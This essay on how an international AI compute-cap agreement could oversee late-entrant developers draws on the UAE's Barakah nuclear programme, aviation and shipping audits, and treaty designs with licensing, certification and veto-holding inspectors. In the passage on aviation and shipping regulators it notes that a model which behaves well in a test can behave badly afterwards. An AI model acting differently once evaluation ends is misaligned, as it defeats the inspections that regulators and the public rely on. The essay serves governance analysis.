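About 30 countries are considering nuclear power or preparing for it, according to ANS's *IAEA’s updated Milestones for nuclear-curious nations include a focus on SMRs*. The UAE is the best example of a country that completed the process. It bought four reactors from South Korea for its Barakah site, west of Abu Dhabi. A review team that arrived soon after the government signed the construction contract found no major gaps in the country's preparations.

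Construction at Barakah began in July 2012, and the first reactor was due to start in 2017. It was nearly complete by then, but the people who would run it weren't ready. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the regulator postponed the start in March 2018 because it doubted the staff's expertise, the same month that a ceremony marked the end of construction. The operating company, Nawah, also attributes the delay to training and regulatory approvals in World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*.

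Part of the problem was that the UAE's operators needed experience at the first Korean reactor of the same design, and according to MEES, an energy newsletter, that reactor was also late. The first group of operators also trained in South Africa and the United States. The regulator licensed the UAE's first reactor in February 2020, almost two years after the ceremony, and it began commercial operation in April 2021. The fourth reactor began commercial operation in September 2024.

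Foreigners did much of the skilled work. By one count, from Zawya, the UAE had 193 certified reactor operators, of whom 69 were Emirati. The nuclear regulator relied on foreigners less. Two-thirds of its 241 employees were Emirati in 2018, and the share later rose to about three-quarters of 254. That later staff is nearly seven times the size of the EU's AI evaluation unit, although the regulator also supervises other uses of radiation. A recent set of 36 inspections at the Barakah plant took almost 1,300 person-days, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Eight inspectors work at the plant permanently.

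The plant's one serious test so far came on 17 May 2026, when a drone set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter and the third reactor lost its outside power supply. Emergency diesel generators took over. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* calls this the first known case of a military attack cutting off an operating commercial reactor's outside power. An IAEA team visited in October and concluded that the response had been effective, but recommended stronger emergency arrangements and better coordination between safety and security, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

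The regulator still has weaknesses. *IAEA recognises UAE's progress in nuclear safety* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, mentions room for improvement in the regulator's staff qualification requirements and its assessment of human and organisational factors. These are close to the problem that delayed the first reactor. The regulator was also still drafting its detailed regulation on fines and other penalties in 2026, five years after commercial operation began.

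Barakah's record is too short to show that its reactors are as safe as older ones elsewhere. By late 2026, its four reactors had run commercially for a combined total of about 16 reactor-years. If the chance of a serious accident is *λ* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−16*λ*), which stays above 5% until *λ* reaches 0.19. Sixteen reactor-years without a serious accident are therefore compatible with a terrible rate of one every five or six reactor-years. Better evidence comes from before startup, when the regulator left an expensive, finished reactor idle until it was satisfied with the staff.

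Long experience with nuclear power hasn't protected other countries from accidents. The three best-known accidents at nuclear power stations happened in the United States (Three Mile Island, 1979), the Soviet Union (Chernobyl, 1986) and Japan (Fukushima, 2011), all of which had been producing nuclear power for decades. These countries also ran many of the world's reactors, so their accidents don't show that newcomers are safer. But the causes included failures that experience should have corrected. Soviet specialists knew about a dangerous flaw in Chernobyl's control rods before the accident, but the operators didn't. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A newcomer that separates regulation from promotion, as the UAE did, starts with an advantage over an experienced country that hasn't done so.

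### What carries over to AI?

The UAE's nuclear power programme is the closest match for a state-backed AI project in a country new to the field. The UAE bought a reactor design, hired foreign staff, trained its own people beside them and set up a regulator years before it had a reactor to run. The same plan could work for a late entrant in AI, but a delay would do it more harm. A reactor can run for decades, so two idle years are only a small part of its working life. A new AI model becomes outdated much faster. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, after two years a rival could match the idle model with about a sixth of the compute. A government would therefore be under strong pressure to let its developer release the model immediately.

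The Milestones approach also assumes far more time than a late AI entrant might take. A fast-growing follower could close a tenfold gap in compute in 1.4 years, about a tenth of the time the IAEA allows for a first nuclear plant.

Operators of the Barakah nuclear plant could learn by watching another reactor of the same design. A late-entrant AI developer could learn as much from an incumbent only if it built a similar model.

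The supplier also had a stake in Barakah's safety. Korea Electric Power Corporation, which led the construction, part-owns the company that runs the plant, and an accident there would make its reactors harder to sell elsewhere. A developer that gives away an open-weight model has much less reason to help a newcomer use it safely, because it earns little or nothing from the newcomer and may not know the newcomer exists. An incumbent that licensed a model and helped run it would have incentives closer to the Korean company's.

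Aviation and shipping regulators can count failures, which AI regulators mostly can't. Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025, enough for differences between regions to show up in a few years. A late entrant might release two large models a year. At one inspection per model, it would need 15 years to reach the 30 inspections that the Paris MoU requires over three years. Ships are also easier to inspect, because an inspector can check whether a fire door shuts properly, while a model that behaves well in a test can still behave badly afterwards. AI regulators will therefore have to judge newcomers mainly on their working practices, and ICAO's experience suggests that such audits can easily end up measuring paperwork.

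Much of this oversight also came after disasters. The FAA began checking foreign regulators because of a crash. The worst air accident of 2025 killed 260 people, but the industry could still investigate it and keep operating, which might not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

Foreign pressure works best on a business that needs foreign customers. An international airline has to land at foreign airports and most merchant ships have to call at foreign ports, so other countries can shut them out. A substandard ship can still avoid European controls by not stopping in Europe. A company that sells AI services abroad is open to the same pressure as airlines and shipping companies, but open-weight releases and models built for a government's own use would largely escape it.

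## What could an agreement require of newcomers, and at what cost?

An agreement could require a newcomer to show that it is careful before it trains near the cap. It could also require the newcomer's government to show that it can regulate, or it could provide for inspectors from abroad. These designs differ in who makes the final decision, which matters most when a government owns the developer.

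A newcomer might be a state-owned company in a country with money and some chips but no AI testing institute. Its training compute is growing fivefold a year, and it wants to train a model with as much compute as the cap allows.

### Permission to train

The most direct rule would be to require a licence for any training near the cap. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which national regulators license each large model (above 10^24 FLOP, for example), each company that trains such models, and each data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

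Before training, a company tells the regulator what data, methods and hardware it will use. The company or an outside tester assesses the risks, and the regulator checks that the training ran on the declared hardware. A company that fails loses access to computing power, because a data centre that served it could lose its own licence.

A company's licence would depend partly on its record of following the rules, and a newcomer has no record. An agreement could let newcomers build one on smaller training runs. A newcomer should have to start hiring evaluators when its training runs reach around 1% of the cap. If its compute grows fivefold a year, that leaves about 2.9 years to train them before it reaches the cap. It could be allowed to wait until 10% to adopt a written stopping rule.

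This design fails at the first step for the state-owned company, because its own government would issue the licence and has nobody who could judge the application.

### Certifying the country

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had adopted the international standards in law and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

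The proposal borrows from aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but add that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

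Certification only matters if other countries act on it. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes two versions. In the basic version, each participating country chooses whether to restrict trade with an uncertified country. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified itself. Governments that wanted to go easy on an uncertified country would then have to get the rules changed rather than simply do nothing. The strong version would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues warn that if one very large market left, others might follow.

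The state-owned company's country would fail its first audit because it has nobody to enforce the rules. If the company needed more foreign chips or foreign customers, its government would have a strong reason to fix this. If the company already had enough chips and worked mainly for its own government, the penalty would do it little harm.

Its government could also move the project to the defence ministry. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack leave out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect it to need separate rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exemptions recur in national laws across its sample, and that governments often regulate defence AI through unpublished rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist.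 A cap agreement with this exemption would exclude some of the newcomers that most need monitoring.

### Borrowed inspectors

A country without a testing institute could ask the international organisation to inspect its companies. Trager and colleagues suggest offering this as a service. The organisation would do the technical work, and the home government would impose any penalties. The country could join sooner and would avoid the expense of building an agency, keeping it up to date and protecting it from hackers. Other countries might also trust the results more than a government's assurances about its own company.

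Suppose ten countries each have one developer, which releases one model a year. By the earlier guesses, ten evaluators cost $5 million a year and the computing for one inspection costs $9 million. Ten separate agencies, each with ten evaluators, would cost $140 million a year. A shared agency with 30 evaluators could do the same ten inspections for $105 million. The larger benefit is that it would need only 30 experienced people instead of 100, and few such people exist.

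Competent testers would now examine the state-owned company's model, but they would report any danger they found to a government that might lose billions by delaying the release. Pooled testing therefore needs to be backed by certification, so that a government that ignores a bad result loses access to chips and markets.

Trager and colleagues expect countries with leading companies to keep using their own regulators, partly to stop technical secrets leaking through an international body. That body's inspectors would then mostly visit newcomers. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance, since its inspections verify the declarations only of countries without nuclear weapons.

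### Inspectors with a veto

MIRI's draft treaty would take the decision away from the home government. Its cap is 10^24 FLOP, so suppose that the state-owned company wants to train just below that. Scher and colleagues set out what would happen:

1. The country declares every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) and moves it to a site that inspectors can reach.
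2. Before training starts, the company shows the treaty's technical body its code and data and estimates how much compute it will use.
3. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. The company may use only training methods on an approved list.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

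A country that stayed outside the treaty would get no chips. If it tried to build a prohibited system anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other steps to disrupt the work.

This design handles the state-owned company best. It doesn't need a national testing institute, and the ministry that owns the company can't approve the run by itself. The limits also apply to training by governments, so moving the project to the defence ministry wouldn't avoid them.

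The United States and China, the two countries with a veto, are also home to most of the leading AI companies. Either could block a foreign rival for commercial or political reasons. The draft agreement includes a process for settling disputes, but its governing council starts with only these two members, and both must agree to every decision.

The inspectors would also examine the training run more closely than they examine the company. A developer with no safety team could get approval if its code, data and methods met the rules. That may be acceptable under a cap of 10^24, which Scher and colleagues chose because they think models trained below it won't be dangerous with current algorithms. Under a cap of 5×10^26, the inspectors would also need to check the company's security, safety staff and power to stop a release.

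### What would incumbents gain by helping?

An agreement can offer help as well as impose conditions. Incumbents could give newcomers their safeguard software and refusal-training data, and experienced regulators could work alongside new ones. For example, after a 2016 aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious weakness, experts from four countries trained the country's officials on site, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the problem.

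Restricted tests are harder to share. Trager and colleagues describe how the IAEA shows its members' intelligence to only a few staff, has them sign confidentiality agreements, and punishes leaks. An international tester could hold incumbents' secret biology questions under similar rules and use them to test the state-owned company's model without showing them to the company.

Incumbents might still prefer to keep their knowledge. Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to explain when a leader would share with a follower. Two states are researching AI, and the leader is ahead by *G* discoveries. In each period:

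- A state can do research at a cost of 1. It then has a probability *ν* of making a discovery and *ϕ* of causing an accident, which costs both states *λ*.
- A discovery that only one state has is worth *α* to that state. Once both have it, each gets *α*/2.
- Any discovery might turn out to be the transformative one that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains *τ* a period and the loser pays *κ*.

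The states can agree that the follower will stop its research and that the leader will give it an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either cheats, both go back to racing.

In one numerical example, *α* is 0.9 and the expected loss from accidents, *λϕ*, is 0.25 for each state doing research. Each state loses 0.5 a period to accidents in a race, and half that under the deal. The leader, who is certain to win, loses 0.45 a period by handing over a discovery, and the follower gains the same amount.

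In this example, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the follower has a good enough chance of winning to keep racing. If it is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable and the final prize is large. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind will stay out of the race.

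Cash wouldn't work as well as shared knowledge. A leader paying in instalments would stop once the follower was too far behind to resume the race, and a follower paid in advance could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to threaten the leader if the leader breaks the deal.

A compute cap would make the deal harder to sustain, because it lets the follower catch up. In the example, a deal that both sides wanted at a gap of two would collapse at a gap of one. A late entrant wants to build AI models itself, so it would be unlikely to give up research altogether. It might instead agree not to release its models' parameters, or not to work on certain algorithms, in return for tested safeguards. Stafford and Trager's model leaves out spending on safety. They expect the deal to reduce the pressure to cut corners, but they don't show that a newcomer who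 receives help becomes more careful.

### Can help make things worse?

Some safety knowledge also helps people make models more capable or more harmful. For example, a regulator that sets a compute threshold may need to know how efficient the best algorithms are. Information used to design tests can reveal how to add abilities to a released model or use the model to cause harm.

Nuclear experts have argued about a similar problem for decades. The IAEA helps countries with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether this arrangement has done more harm than good. Stafford and Trager take a more favourable view, pointing out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. But alliances also persuaded some countries to do without them, so these numbers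 don't show how much the IAEA's help achieved.

Much of what a careless newcomer lacks, such as instructions for an incident drill or examples of refused requests, would do little to help it train a much stronger model. Incumbents could publish such material freely and leave dangerous test questions with a trusted tester. A regulator can also estimate an algorithm's efficiency from a model's test scores and training compute, without seeing the algorithm.

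Help with safety could also encourage a newcomer to take more risks. In the earlier race calculation, a trailing team that could raise its chance of winning from 10% to 40% by cutting corners did so only if its enmity towards its rivals was above 0.27. If borrowed safeguards halve the chance that such a win ends in disaster, from 20% to 10%, the threshold falls to 0.13. A team with an enmity of 0.2 then starts cutting corners, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from zero to 4%.

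Help that speeds up careful work has the opposite effect. If ready-made tests raised the careful team's chance of winning from 10% to 25%, and cutting corners stayed as dangerous as before, the threshold would rise to 0.53. Quick inspections and ready-made tests may therefore be safer to provide than safeguards that make cutting corners less dangerous.

The size of this problem depends on how much a small lead matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when slightly better technology makes victory much more likely. If a cap prevents anyone from gaining a decisive lead, incumbents can help newcomers with less fear of encouraging recklessness.

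### Rules that apply only to the newcomer

Many late entrants will start by adapting someone else's model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically that a weak rule applied only to the company adapting the model can make the product less safe, even though that company decides what the final product does.

In their simplest version, safety is a single number. The original developer brings the model to a safety level *β_0*, at a cost of *c_0β_0²*. The adapter raises it to *β_1*, at a cost of *c_1*(*β_1* − *β_0*)². Customers pay *rβ_1* in total, which the two companies share. For an example, let *r* be 4, let *c_0* and *c_1* be 1, and split the revenue equally. (In the full model, the companies bargain over the split.)

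| Rule | Original developer's level | Final level | Original developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Adapter must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| Adapter must reach 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Original developer must reach 1.1 and adapter 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without a rule, each company adds 1 to the product's safety level, for a total of 2. If the adapter must reach 1.8, the original developer can save money by doing no safety work and leaving the adapter to pay for all of it. The final product is then less safe than it would have been without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 backfires. A stricter rule for the adapter improves safety but takes all the adapter's profit. When the rule covers both companies, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they would without a rule, because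 each can count on the other to do its share.

This result applies best to a newcomer that licenses an incumbent's model and shares its revenue. If the state-owned company starts from a free download, the original developer earns nothing from the product. In Laufer and colleagues' model, that developer would do no safety work even without a rule, so the rule couldn't reduce it. A real developer might still do some to protect its reputation. The result also doesn't cover a newcomer that trains its own model from scratch, since it isn't adapting anyone else's, and it leaves out the chance of a catastrophe that harms outsiders. Even so, it is a good reason for an agreement to require testing of the incumbents' original models as well as newcomers' adaptations.

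### Are the rules fair to newcomers?

Incumbents would probably write most of the safety rules and could use them to keep out competitors. They might require a long record of compliance, or security that only a very rich company could afford. A government that suspected this might refuse to join and instead build its own chips or buy smuggled ones. Its developers, who are among those most in need of supervision, would then be outside the agreement.

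The usual answer is that the same standard should bind everyone. Trade law gives countries a reason to accept this, because it lets them restrict imports for safety but not use safety as an excuse to protect their own industries. Equal rules would also test whether incumbents were sincere. For example, a rule requiring human uplift trials would have caught all nine companies in the AI Safety Index in mid-2026.

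But the same rule can be much harder on a small developer, because many of the costs don't depend on its size. Suppose compliance costs $14 million a year, for ten evaluators and one inspection. The next table compares that with the price of one training run, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its maximum speed.

| Cap (FLOP) | Cost of one run at the cap | Compliance cost compared with the run |
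|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.1 million | 12 times as much |
| 10^25 | $11 million | 1.2 times as much |
| 5×10^26 | $560 million | 2.5% |
| 10^27 | $1.1 billion | 1.2% |

At a high cap, a developer that can pay for the training can easily pay for the safety work. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same requirements would shut out nearly every small company, while an incumbent with billions in revenue could easily afford them. Weaker models may justify cheaper tests, and one inspection could cover several similar models. Richer member countries could also cover the costs. MIRI's draft treaty charges its regular budget to the members of its governing council, so a small country wouldn't have to pay for the inspectors sent to it.

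For the state-owned company, money may matter less than who makes the decisions. Trager and colleagues want countries without leading AI companies to have seats on the international organisation's board, with safeguards against using it for political ends. A government might accept foreign inspectors if it had a vote, a way to appeal and a reliable supply of chips. Accepting them would be much harder if American and Chinese companies never had to admit the same inspectors. The American and Chinese governments have strong reasons to keep those inspectors out.
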